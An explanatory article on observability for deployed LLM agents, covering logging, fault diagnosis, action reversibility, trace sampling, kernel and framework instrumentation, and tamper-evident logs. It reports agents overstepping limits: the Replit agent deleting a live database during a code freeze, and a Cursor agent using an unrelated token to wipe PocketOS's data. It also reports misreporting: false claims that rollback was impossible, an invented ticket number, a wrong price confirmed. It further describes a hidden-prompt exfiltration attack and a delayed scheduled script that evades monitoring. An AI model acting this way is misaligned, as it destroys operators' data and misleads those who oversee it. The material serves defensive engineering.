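# Logging, diagnosis and explanation for deployed autonomous software agents

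## What an operator needs to see

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Spacecraft and industrial plants have used such software for decades. In a newer kind, the LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions and calls other programs, known as tools, to look up records, send messages or move money. The operator of any agent needs logging to find out what it did, diagnosis to find out what went wrong, and explanation to find out why it chose as it did.

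Suppose a retailer uses an LLM agent to handle refunds. A customer has two orders, a $400 coffee machine that works and a $40 kettle that arrived cracked, and asks for a refund for the kettle. The agent reads the message, the refund policy and both order records, then uses the payment tool to refund $400 instead of $40 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The numbers are invented, but the workflow follows a test task that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent System Operations*. In their experiment, a program receives a refund request, reads the policy and two order records, and updates one of the orders. They produced faulty runs by changing a single decision, for example by making the program pick the other order, skip the policy check or work from an outdated observation.

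The retailer is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs a deployed agent and is responsible for it, whether or not they developed the model. That responsibility can be legal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer about discounted bereavement fares. The customer submitted his own screenshots of the conversation as evidence, according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*. An operator that keeps no record of its own has to rely on the customer's evidence of what the agent said.

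### Three questions about one refund

The retailer will first want to know what happened. It can find out from telemetry, which is all the data a running system sends out about itself. The code or device that produces these data is called instrumentation. A log is a time-stamped record of events. One line in a sample log from Wang, Pei and colleagues, stamped 10:21:03.458, records that a policy-checking agent found a customer eligible for a refund of 1,299 on a defective product. A trace is the linked record of one run, showing which step caused which. It is made up of spans, each of which records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, and points to its parent step. The trace of the wrong refund would contain a span for each record the agent read, one for the model call that chose an order and one for the payment.

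The links matter as soon as several programs share the work. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so that following one request from agent to agent means joining the logs. With traces, its developers can work back from a wrong answer to its source, which may be a call to a model or a tool, or the choice of which agent should take the request. (Shared formats for traces exist, but the logic is the same in any format.)

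An agent's statements to a customer are poor evidence of what it did. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, a trade-press report, mentions a support agent at Meta that gave a customer an invented ticket number. With a complete log of tool calls, an operator can settle such a claim immediately by checking whether any call created the ticket.

The operator next needs to know which fault caused the wrong payment. A fault is the underlying defect or disturbance, and a failure is the visible departure from what the system should do, in this case the $400 payment. The fault might be a stale copy of the order list, a missing policy check or a slip by the model, and diagnosis means inferring which of these explains the observations. A failure can appear some time after the fault that caused it. In the same sample log, the payment interface rejects a refund at 10:21:03.782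 because a required field is missing. The defect was already there 321 milliseconds earlier, when the policy-checking agent passed on a field named "reason" and the next program expected "refund reason code". *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives an example with a wider gap, in which a stale memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

That log at least contains an error line, whereas the wrong refund produces none because the payment service did what the agent instructed. *Towards an Agent Operating System* warns that the code 200, which a web service returns to report success, is no evidence of correctness. Wang, Pei and colleagues give the example of an expense agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Every span completes successfully as the agent parses the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the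 reimbursement.

The retailer will also ask why the agent chose to pay $400. An explanation is an account of why the agent chose an action, and it may be true or false. Perhaps the model wrote, just before the payment call, that the coffee machine was the damaged item. That sentence is a possible explanation, but the retailer cannot assume that it describes what produced the choice. Often the logs contain no such sentence. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Reasoning is probably kept less often because code can capture a tool call as it happens, whereas someone has to arrange for the reasoning to be exposed before it can be stored.

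A full answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A complete and correct trace may show that the agent read both orders and paid on the coffee machine. The fault lies in the database if it had swapped the two product names, and somewhere in the agent if the names were right. An operator can't tell which from the trace, because it records what the lookup returned but not what it should have returned.

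Finding the faulty step does not explain the agent's choice either. In the experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues, a diagnostic program identified the exact causal step in all 72 faulty runs. The agent went wrong because the experimenters had altered its decision, but the program did not need that information to find the step. Faults that researchers plant one at a time are also much easier to find than those in live traffic. Even a true explanation may still leave much to investigate. Suppose the agent paid $400 because it followed a sentence on the policy page instructing it to refund the customer's most expensive recent order. The retailer still has to find out how that sentence got onto the page and whether the payment service paid twice after a timeout.

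In a similar case from July 2026, Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company's agent confirmed the wrong figure when the customer queried it. According to CXM, the company shut the agent down once it learned of the error, and said that it had identified and corrected the root cause. The agent's message shows what happened, and the typo explains the number. But correcting the email would not explain why the agent repeated the number when questioned instead of checking it against a price list, if it had access to one.

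*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) gives a slightly different list of operator's questions: what did the agent do, why, and was it allowed? Answering the last one means comparing what happened with the rules in force at the time, so the record has to include those rules or the result of the permission check. The check may not help much with the wrong refund, because a $400 payment can be well under the agent's spending limit and still be issued for the wrong order.

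### What observability means, and where the analogy ends

Observability is the degree to which an operator can work out a system's internal state from its telemetry. Software engineers took the word from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, treats a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. The outputs are the variables that someone can observe directly. In a linear system, the equations only multiply the state variables by given coefficients and add the results. Kalman calls such a system completely observable if no choice of coordinates splits the state variables into two groups, one of which affects neither the other group nor the outputs. In other words, no part of the state can change without eventually affecting an output.

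A cart rolling freely along a straight track illustrates the test. Its state has two variables, position and velocity. At each time step, the velocity is added to the position and stays the same. In matrix form this is x(k+1) = A x(k), where A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The sensor reading is y(k) = C x(k), where C specifies what the sensor measures. With two state variables, the test is to stack C on top of CA and find the rank of the resulting observability matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Both variables can be recovered only if the rank is 2.

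If the sensor measures position, C is (1, 0), CA is (1, 1), and the rank is 2. From readings of 3 and then 5, the engineer can work out that the cart started at 3 with a velocity of 2. If the sensor measures velocity, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank is 1. Readings of 2, 2 and 2 fit a cart that started at 3 as well as one that started at 300, and no number of further readings would distinguish them. If the sensor reports only the sum of position and velocity, C is (1, 1), CA is (1, 2), and the rank is 2. From readings of 5 and then 7, the engineer can recover both the starting position of 3 and the velocity of 2.

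Kalman proved that, in general, this rank equals the number of observable state variables for a linear system with constant coefficients. Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, works through the continuous-time version of the cart with the same three sensors and reaches the same conclusions. Hogg (2025) points out in *Advanced Control Systems* that the choice of sensor is a design decision, since each additional output costs money to measure.

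In software too, collecting more data does not make up for measuring the wrong thing. A retailer could log the amount and status code of every refund for ten years and still be unable to tell which version of the policy the agent had read.

The matrix A usually has no known counterpart for the internal state of an LLM agent. The engineer can infer a velocity of 2 from readings of 3 and 5 only because she already knows how velocity changes position. An operator can't simply recover such a model from outside the agent, either. Kalman showed that experiments relating inputs to outputs identify only the part of a linear system that the inputs can affect and the outputs reveal. He wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case, which includes language models.

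Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) apply the concept of observability to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They define the state as the window of text that the model reads at each step. An observer who sees all of that text can trivially recover the state, and they conclude that such a model is observable. But if the model has a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that the observer cannot see, several different internal trajectories can produce the same visible words.

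Even the favourable half of the result is limited. Someone with the full text and the model's weights can recompute every number inside the network, but they cannot use the theorem to work out which of those numbers tipped the choice toward the coffee machine. An operator who rents the model from a provider does not have the weights and may not see every instruction the provider adds.

There is no settled unit of observation for an agent. *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that a single model call is too fine, that a whole run is expensive to store, and that a distribution over runs would require many repetitions, which production does not provide. Agents therefore have no equivalent of control theory's rank test for observability, and an operator has to judge observability one question at a time. For example, an operator may be able to tell which order the agent refunded but not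 why.

### A spacecraft, a plant and an LLM agent

A spacecraft's operator is the agency or company that flies the mission, working through a team on the ground. The team can't inspect the craft in person and sees only what the onboard instruments measure and the radio link has room to carry, such as temperatures, voltages, switch positions, the craft's orientation and a list of the commands it has executed. But the engineers know the machine's physics from its design and can calculate what a healthy craft should report. This puts them close to Kalman's situation and makes it possible for onboard software to diagnose faults from a model. Their main handicap is delay. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a correction reaches a craft there at least 6 to 44 minutes after the event that called for it, and later if no antenna was listening. The craft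 has to handle anything more urgent on its own.

In an industrial plant such as a refinery, software holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. Plant engineers usually call the person at the console the "operator", but the operator accountable for the plant is the company that runs it. Its staff get continuous readings from many instruments and understand the process fairly well, though pipes foul and sensors drift. Unlike the spacecraft team, they can send a colleague to read a gauge or take a sample. A person at the console can override the software within seconds, but the process may take minutes or hours to respond. Their attention can run short, because one fault can set off many alarms at once.

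The operator of an LLM agent is typically a business like the retailer, running a model that another company developed. The operator controls the harness, which Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe as the layer around the model that supplies its memory, procedures and connections to tools, along with constraints and observability. Everything that passes through the harness is text or data, so the operator can record the prompts, replies and tool calls in full, in far more detail than a spacecraft could send home. Wang, Pei and colleagues note that an operator who runs an open model on its own machines can also collect hidden-layer values and the scores the model gives to each candidate next word, but there is no design document for interpreting these numbers.

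Operators have little time to step in. In the sample log, the payment interface rejects the call 670 milliseconds after the planning agent splits the refund request into steps, too soon for anyone watching a screen to intervene. An operator can either build a pause into the harness, so that a person approves the payment before it goes out, or act afterwards, as the toilet-paper company did when it switched off its agent.

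## Deciding how much to record: reversibility, cost of failure and access

An operator who lets an agent act without pausing relies on being able to correct its mistakes afterwards, which works only if someone can still undo the action when the mistake is discovered. How much to log therefore depends on what the agent is about to do. For example, a retailer needs a fuller record of a refund than of a lookup in its order database.

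The operator goes through the agent's possible actions one by one. For each action, the operator works out how to undo it and how long that remains possible, and estimates how much harm a mistake would do. The operator then decides what to record, in how many runs, and whether the action needs a check before it is taken. The review has to cover everything that the agent's passwords and access tokens permit, which can go far beyond what its developers meant it to do.

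### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives formal definitions of three classes. An action is reversible if it has an exact inverse, so that carrying out the action and then the inverse leaves the outside world as it was. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a second action can bring the world into an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such second action exists or if the cost would be prohibitive. (Actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading an order, need no undoing.)

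In *Task-State Governance* (2026), ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is reversible, a mistaken notification is compensable by a cancellation message, and deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement is irreversible. Calling the wrong refund irreversible may be too strict, since the retailer can ask for the extra $360 back or deduct it from a later order, but either remedy depends on the customer.

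*POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in LLM agents to the saga, a database technique that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In a saga, each step of a long job has a compensating step, and if the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If an agent had reserved a kettle and then booked a courier before the job failed, it would cancel the courier and then release the kettle. In SagaLLM, a recent system, a language model writes the compensating steps when it plans the job, so those steps can contain mistakes too.

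A tool's name is not enough to classify an action. An apology can make up for an email that quotes the wrong delivery date, but not for one that sends a customer's address to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, has labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels do not give the inverse action, who has the authority to perform it, what compensation costs or how long the old data remain available. The MCP specification also cautions against trusting labels from an untrusted source. The operator has to get the missing facts from the service behind the tool, preferably by trying to undo an action.

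Removing an action from the agent's context, the text its model reads, does not undo the action. *Revisable by Design* treats the context and the outside world as separate states, and only the context can always be rolled back. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before a refund, the customer still has the money, and the agent may issue the refund again because its context no longer shows the first one. The record of payments therefore has to survive the rollback.

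The record also has to contain a handle, which is the data that identifies what to reverse, such as a payment reference or the previous value of a field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, stresses that a system must record the handle at the moment it acts. Rollback was the rarest capability among the surveyed systems, and even fewer of them could reverse effects in the outside world.

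### The recovery condition

The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse its effect. Call its length w. Let d be the detection delay, from the action to the moment someone notices the mistake, and r the repair time, which includes working out what to reverse. The operator can recover only if

d + r ≤ w.

Suppose an agent deletes a database at 17:00 on a Friday, and the hosting service keeps deleted data for 48 hours. If staff first notice at 9:00 on Monday, d is 64 hours and they are too late to restore the data, however good their logs are. An alarm that reached someone within an hour would leave at least 47 hours to restore it. The wrong refund can take much longer to detect. A customer who has received $360 too much may not complain, so the error could go unnoticed until the retailer next reconciles its accounts.

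An operator can try to meet the condition by detecting mistakes sooner, repairing them faster or lengthening the window. Lengthening the window may be easiest. For example, the operator could hold each refund in a queue for an hour before paying it. The window may also depend on a setting that somebody has changed. Replit, a platform for building software, keeps a continuous history of each live database for 7 days by default. Customers can shorten this to 6 hours, switch it off or, on some plans, extend it to 28 days.

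If none of these measures is enough, the action has to be checked before the agent takes it, because a log can only explain the loss afterwards.

### Three deleted databases

A well-known deletion also happened on Replit in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the platform could not enforce it. The development and live versions of the application shared a database, so the agent could reach the live data during ordinary development work.

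When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database had been destroyed, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025). He then found that the rollback did work, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the exact method is unclear. Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback covered database changes (The Stack, 2025), but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups. Lemkin could have lost recoverable data by believing the agent, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

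Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback system. Currently, rolling back to a checkpoint does not change the live database, which has its own recovery tool. That tool replaces all the live data with an earlier version, and the customer can then restore an even earlier version but not a later one. A hasty restore could therefore erase valid orders that arrived after the deletion, so the restore also needs to be checked before anyone runs it.

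In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The deletion took 9 seconds. Crane noticed it almost at once and alerted Railway within 10 minutes, but he had no undo window.

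Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it through the dashboard, its web control panel. The agent had used the programming interface (API), where deletion took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had run into this difference eleven days earlier. In antjanlaban's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. An operator who had classed "delete a volume" as reversible after trying it in the dashboard would have been wrong about deletion through the API.

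Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which survived because they were stored outside the deleted volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. Crane could not have planned on that, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API can now be undone within 48 hours as well.

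Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent announced a destructive command and its operator let it continue. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. When he wanted to remove some duplicates, the agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as the cleaner method, and he did not object. But the agent had loaded an older file that listed his live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's event log still showed a 2 a.m. backup, but Grigorev could not open it. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

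### Storing the intent before the action

Grigorev knew which command the agent was about to run, but he needed to know what it would delete. A useful record of intent includes the command, its arguments, who approved it, and its exact targets, such as the volume's identifier and the live service that depends on it. A person or a program can then compare the targets with the task. The harness should look up the targets itself, because the agent's description may contain the mistake the check is meant to catch.

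The harness must also store this record where it will survive a crash or a power cut before the action begins. Databases follow the same rule in write-ahead logging. To move $40 between two accounts, a database has to change two balances, and a power cut between the changes would leave $40 missing. The database therefore writes both changes to a log on disk before it alters either stored balance. When it restarts, it completes the transfers marked as committed in the log and reverses the others.

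*SAFEFLOW* (2025) adapts write-ahead logging to agents. The system marks an action's log entry as complete once the action succeeds, and after a crash it replays only the incomplete entries. Replaying is riskier for a payment than for a change to a balance inside the database. Suppose the harness records its intent to refund $40, the payment service pays, and the harness crashes before it marks the entry complete. If it replays the entry, the customer receives $80. The incomplete entry shows only that the payment may have happened, so the harness has to check with the payment service whether it did. Alternatively, if the service uses unique keys to reject duplicate requests, the harness can attach a key to each refund and reuse it on replay.

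In *LogAct* (2026), an agent can execute a command only after a durable log contains both the command and enough votes for it. An operator who adopts such a rule has to accept that the agent cannot take irreversible actions while the log is unavailable. The operator could still let it take reversible ones and record them temporarily in a local log.

### Weighing the cost of failure

Some payments are too small to be worth a person's approval. If 0.1% of refunds are wrong and an approval costs $1 of staff time, approval is worth its cost when the loss from a wrong refund exceeds $1,000, because 0.1% of $1,000 is $1. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the threshold doubles to $2,000. This calculation is of little use for a rare catastrophe such as the loss of the customer database, because nobody knows the failure rate and the business might not survive a single case. The operator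 should require a check on any action that could cause such a loss, whatever the calculated average.

The requirements for the retailer's agent might look like this. The times are invented, and the $1,000 limit assumes a reviewer who catches every mistake.

| Action | Class | Undo window | Detection plus repair | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | No outside effect | Not needed | Not needed | Log which version the agent read; keep full traces for a sample |
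| Change a delivery address | Reversible | 24 hours, until dispatch | 2 hours | Record the old and new address every time |
| Refund up to $1,000 | Compensable | 30 days, while customers usually cooperate | 10 days, with weekly reconciliation | Keep the full trace and payment reference every time |
| Refund over $1,000 | Compensable | 30 days | 10 days | As above, and a person approves the stored intent first |
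| Delete a customer's account | Irreversible | None | Any | Store the intent and check the exact target first |

### Sampling and storage

Operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, usually at random. This reduces the work of recording, because the programs involved can skip it for runs that aren't selected. But the decision comes before anyone knows which runs will fail. If a system handles 10,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them fail, it has 10 failed runs a day, and a random 1% sample preserves one of these every ten days on average. The chance of preserving none in a given ten days is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). When a customer disputes a particular refund, there is a 99% chance that the retailer has no trace of it.

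In tail sampling, the system decides whether to keep a run's spans after the run ends. It can keep every run that produced an error and 1% of the rest, which in this example comes to about 110 traces a day. The drawback is that it must first record and temporarily hold every span, and bring together spans from several programs.

Tail sampling also misses any failure that isn't visible by the end of the run. The wrong refund produces no error, so its trace has the same 1% chance of being kept as that of a correct one. The retailer would do better to keep every trace that contains a payment, at least until the next reconciliation is over, and to sample only the runs that changed nothing. Traces therefore have to be kept for at least as long as it takes to detect a failure, and the law may require longer.

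Keeping full traces is often affordable. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for the full traces in its fault-diagnosis benchmark. At four bytes a token, that is about 432 KB. If every run produced a trace of that size, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 4.3 GB of data daily, or about 790 GB over six months. Storing all 790 GB would cost about $16 a month at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

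The estimate is rough because a few very long runs can push the average well above the median. But even if every run were as long as the largest trace in the benchmark, about 638,000 tokens, six months of traces would take up about 4.7 terabytes and cost about $93 a month at the same price. At this scale, storage costs give the retailer little reason to discard traces. The case for sampling is much stronger at ten million runs a day, when median-sized traces would fill 4.3 terabytes every day.

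### Limits on access

A trace is only useful if the operator can retrieve it. At 4 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for a distant spacecraft, a 432 KB trace takes over 14 minutes to send, so even a continuous link could carry only 100 a day. The craft therefore has to send summaries and keep the full record on board until the ground team asks for parts of it.

Zhang and colleagues reduce each span to a one-line summary that could serve as a model, giving its type, duration, output size and a short preview. In their example, a span of 13,802 characters shrinks to 245. A hundred such lines would take 49 seconds to send at the same rate. However, someone has to decide in advance what each line contains. If a fault shows only in the omitted text, the ground team may not think to request that text before newer data overwrite it.

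Delay is a separate problem that a faster link does not remove. When Mars is farthest away, the ground team can't correct an action there if its undo window is shorter than 44 minutes, even if they spot the mistake as soon as the data arrive. Such an action is irreversible for the ground team, so the check has to run on board.

Some industrial plants keep their control networks disconnected from the outside world, so they can't use a cloud log service and a supplier's engineers can't examine faults remotely. Staff can store the records on a machine inside the network and carry copies out, or use a hardware link that lets data out but nothing in. Carrying copies out weekly can delay detection by up to a week for faults that only outside specialists would recognise. An agent on such a network also can't call a model hosted by an outside provider, so the plant has to run the model itself.

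An operator who rents a model depends on records that the provider holds and may refuse to share, including the model's hidden reasoning. The operator can still store the exact request and reply, the model version and the provider's reference number for the call. The provider can use that number to find its own record of the call later, if it still has one. The contract should therefore specify how long the provider keeps its records and how quickly it must answer. Grigorev had no arrangement for urgent help when his database disappeared, so that night he upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill.

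Privacy or secrecy can prevent an operator from storing content that it could collect. A customer's message may include health details or a card number. The retailer can keep what it needs to reverse an action, such as the order number, the amount and the payment reference, and replace the message with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. If the customer later produces the message, the retailer can recalculate the code and check whether the agent received the same words. The calculation should include a secret key, because otherwise anyone could recover a short entry such as a refund amount by calculating the code for every amount up to $1,000 and looking for a match.

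A fingerprint does not help an engineer find the sentence that misled the model. To make that possible, the retailer could store the full text encrypted, restrict who may read it and delete it once the detection delay has passed. If a law or contract forbids storing the text even this way, the retailer should check the agent's actions before they are carried out, while the text is still available.

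## Placing the recording points and protecting the record

Once the retailer has decided which traces to keep in full, it has to decide where in the system to capture them. Wang, Sun and colleagues distinguish two methods. Integrated instrumentation is recording code inside the agent's framework, the software library that runs its loop of model calls and tool calls. This code may be a function wrapper, a callback that the framework runs when an event occurs, or a hook that the framework provides for recording. Boundary interception captures the agent's traffic where it leaves the framework, such as at a gateway (a program that relays requests to a service), in the network, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives programs access to files and the network.

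Code inside the framework can read the agent's plan and identify which step is running, but a framework update can break that code. The code also misses whatever the agent does through other programs. Interception can catch those effects, but someone then has to work out which of the agent's steps caused them.

### Instrumentation inside the framework

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces an agent's public functions with wrappers. Suppose the retailer's agent has a function called "refund". When the agent calls it, the wrapper writes a start entry with the time and a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, and writes another entry with the duration and a summary of the result. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would have without the wrapper.

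AgentTrace collects three kinds of data, called surfaces. The operational surface holds function calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning the model marks off from its answer. The contextual surface holds requests to databases, web services and other outside systems, which the package captures by patching the standard libraries that send them. Entries from all three carry the identifier of the run, so an engineer can see which request belongs to which function call.

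The retailer would have to check that the summaries contain the order number and the amount, because AlSayyad and colleagues give the number of arguments and the type of the result as examples. The package also lets the agent continue when logging fails, which is reasonable for a lookup but unsafe for an irreversible action. AlSayyad and colleagues describe low overhead as a design goal, but they report no measurement of it and no test of whether the traces help anyone find a fault.

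Wrappers also miss what happens outside the framework. If the agent calls a function that runs a script, the wrapper records the call but not the files that the script changes. *Agent-Warden* (2026) gives this as a reason to record in the kernel as well, since one instruction can trigger operating-system actions that never appear in the agent's own record.

### Interception in the kernel

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent without changing its code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic and copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. Another set records when the agent, or any process descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection.

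The model's replies and the system's actions share no identifier, so AgentSight has to infer which ones belong together. It checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. For example, if a reply contains an instruction to read orders.csv and a child process of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three checks succeed. A second language model then reads the matched trace and describes anything suspicious.

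Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each. AgentSight slowed it by 3.4% when it studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program, an average of 2.9%. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tested AgentSight again on similar tasks, with five runs each, and measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. With a cut-down version of their own tool, the compilation task ran 0.1% faster than with no tool, presumably by chance, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. Still, AgentSight slowed the agent by less than 5% on every task in both studies.

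Three case studies test what AgentSight can detect. In one, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read a system file of user accounts and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack. In the other two, the tool exposed a research agent that kept repeating a failing web search, and delays among six coding agents that were waiting for one another's locked files. Zheng and colleagues give no rates of missed faults or false alarms, so these cases don't show how often the tool would work.

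AgentSight's matching fails if the effect comes too late or from an unrelated process. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an agent writes a script and an entry that tells the system's scheduler to run it every hour, then exits. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which connects to an attacker's machine. AgentSight cannot link this connection to the agent's actions because the scheduler does not descend from the agent and the time window has closed.

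AgentLoupe deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and passing it on to the files the agent writes. The scheduler picks up the label when it opens the script, and so does the connection that follows. In two test cases, Bao and colleagues traced a delayed effect back to the exchange that caused it. They infer AgentSight's failure from its design and have not yet run both tools side by side on these cases. They have also not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. The extra tracking raised the overhead to between 4.5% and 8%.

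Kernel probes also depend partly on the agent's software, because they have to attach to the particular encryption library the agent uses. The operator also needs control of the machine. For refunds, the probes record at the wrong point, because a connection to the payment service does not show whether the service paid.

A gateway suits refunds better. If the gateway holds the payment credential and the agent does not, every refund has to pass through the gateway, which can record the order, the amount and the payment service's response. The harness can attach the run's identifier to each request so that the request can be traced to its run. The retailer would therefore combine wrappers with a payment gateway, and add kernel probes if the agent can run its own commands. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, few logging systems combine internal and external recording in this way.

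### What to record

Each kind of data in the following table earns its place through a failure that the operator could not diagnose without it.

| What to record | A failure that needs it |
|---|---|
| Run and agent identity, including which agent called which | Agents keep handing a task to new agents until the system reaches its limit. Without identities, these look like separate requests. |
| Inputs and results, including the exact text the model received | The harness drops old messages to save space, among them "refund only the damaged item". The full conversation still contains the instruction, so the agent seems to have ignored it. |
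| Timing and cost | A customer receives two refunds. Without timings, an engineer cannot tell whether the second followed a timeout or was a new decision. |
| Stated reasoning | The agent misreads either the customer's message or the policy, and both mistakes lead to the same $400 payment. |
| Permissions in force | An agent deletes a database. Without the credential's permissions at that moment, nobody can tell whether it was too broad or a check failed. |

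The survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues lists both the endless delegation and the dropped instruction as failures. To diagnose the double refund, it also helps to record the model's proposed action separately from the command that ran, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does. If the harness retried a payment by itself, this format would show one proposal and two executions. It also records the policy version that applied and the person who approved the action.

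Researchers disagree about whether to record an agent's stated reasoning. AgentTrace stores it, whereas Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. An operator who is allowed to keep it probably should, at least for consequential actions. Even if the reasoning is false, it may lead the engineer to a message or policy worth checking, and nobody can recover the original words later if they were not recorded.

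Logging systems record reasoning and permissions inconsistently, and Wang, Sun and colleagues found the same of the links between agents, even in systems that log each agent's own calls in detail. Links need particular care because complete logs from two agents may not be enough to match their records. If one agent sends ten similar requests and the other receives ten, an engineer needs a shared identifier to pair them up.

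These findings rest on only 16 of the survey's 90 studies, the ones mainly about logging. Those studies describe research systems, and the survey excluded industrial documentation, so commercial products may record more or less.

### Protecting the record

A detailed record can still be wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) found that in all 16 agent frameworks it examined, only the harness wrote the record. People and language models who read such records could name the fault in up to nine runs in ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the experimenters had made. The experimenters then had the sandbox around the agent keep its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record showed what the harness had left out or added.

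The retailer can add a second writer by having the payment gateway keep its own log under an account that neither the agent nor the harness can use. The storage should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries and rejects changes to old ones. AgentTrace's local log file is append-only in a weaker sense. The package only adds lines to the end, but an agent that can run commands under the same account may be able to edit or delete the file.

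A second writer does not record actions that bypass it, and it does not protect a customer from a dishonest retailer that controls both logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

#### Hash chaining

A hash is a short code calculated from data, like the fingerprints in the previous section. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's code, so a change to one entry affects all the later codes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) calculates each code from the previous code, the entry's number and its content. With invented codes, shortened from the usual 64 characters, the record of the wrong refund might look like this:

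| Number | Entry | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read both orders | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Refund $400 | a41f | 77c2 |
| 3 | Tell customer the money is on its way | 77c2 | e09b |

Suppose someone changes $400 to $40 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates its code gets 5d10 instead of 77c2. If the culprit replaces the stored code with 5d10, it no longer matches entry 3, which still lists 77c2 as the previous code. But the culprit can recalculate entry 3 too, making the whole chain consistent again. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. The checking program in *BioFirewall* (2026) can therefore compare the chain with a latest code and entry count kept elsewhere, although the current release doesn't include an outside store for them. An auditor who holds "3 entries, ending in e09b" would catch both the rewrite and the deletion.

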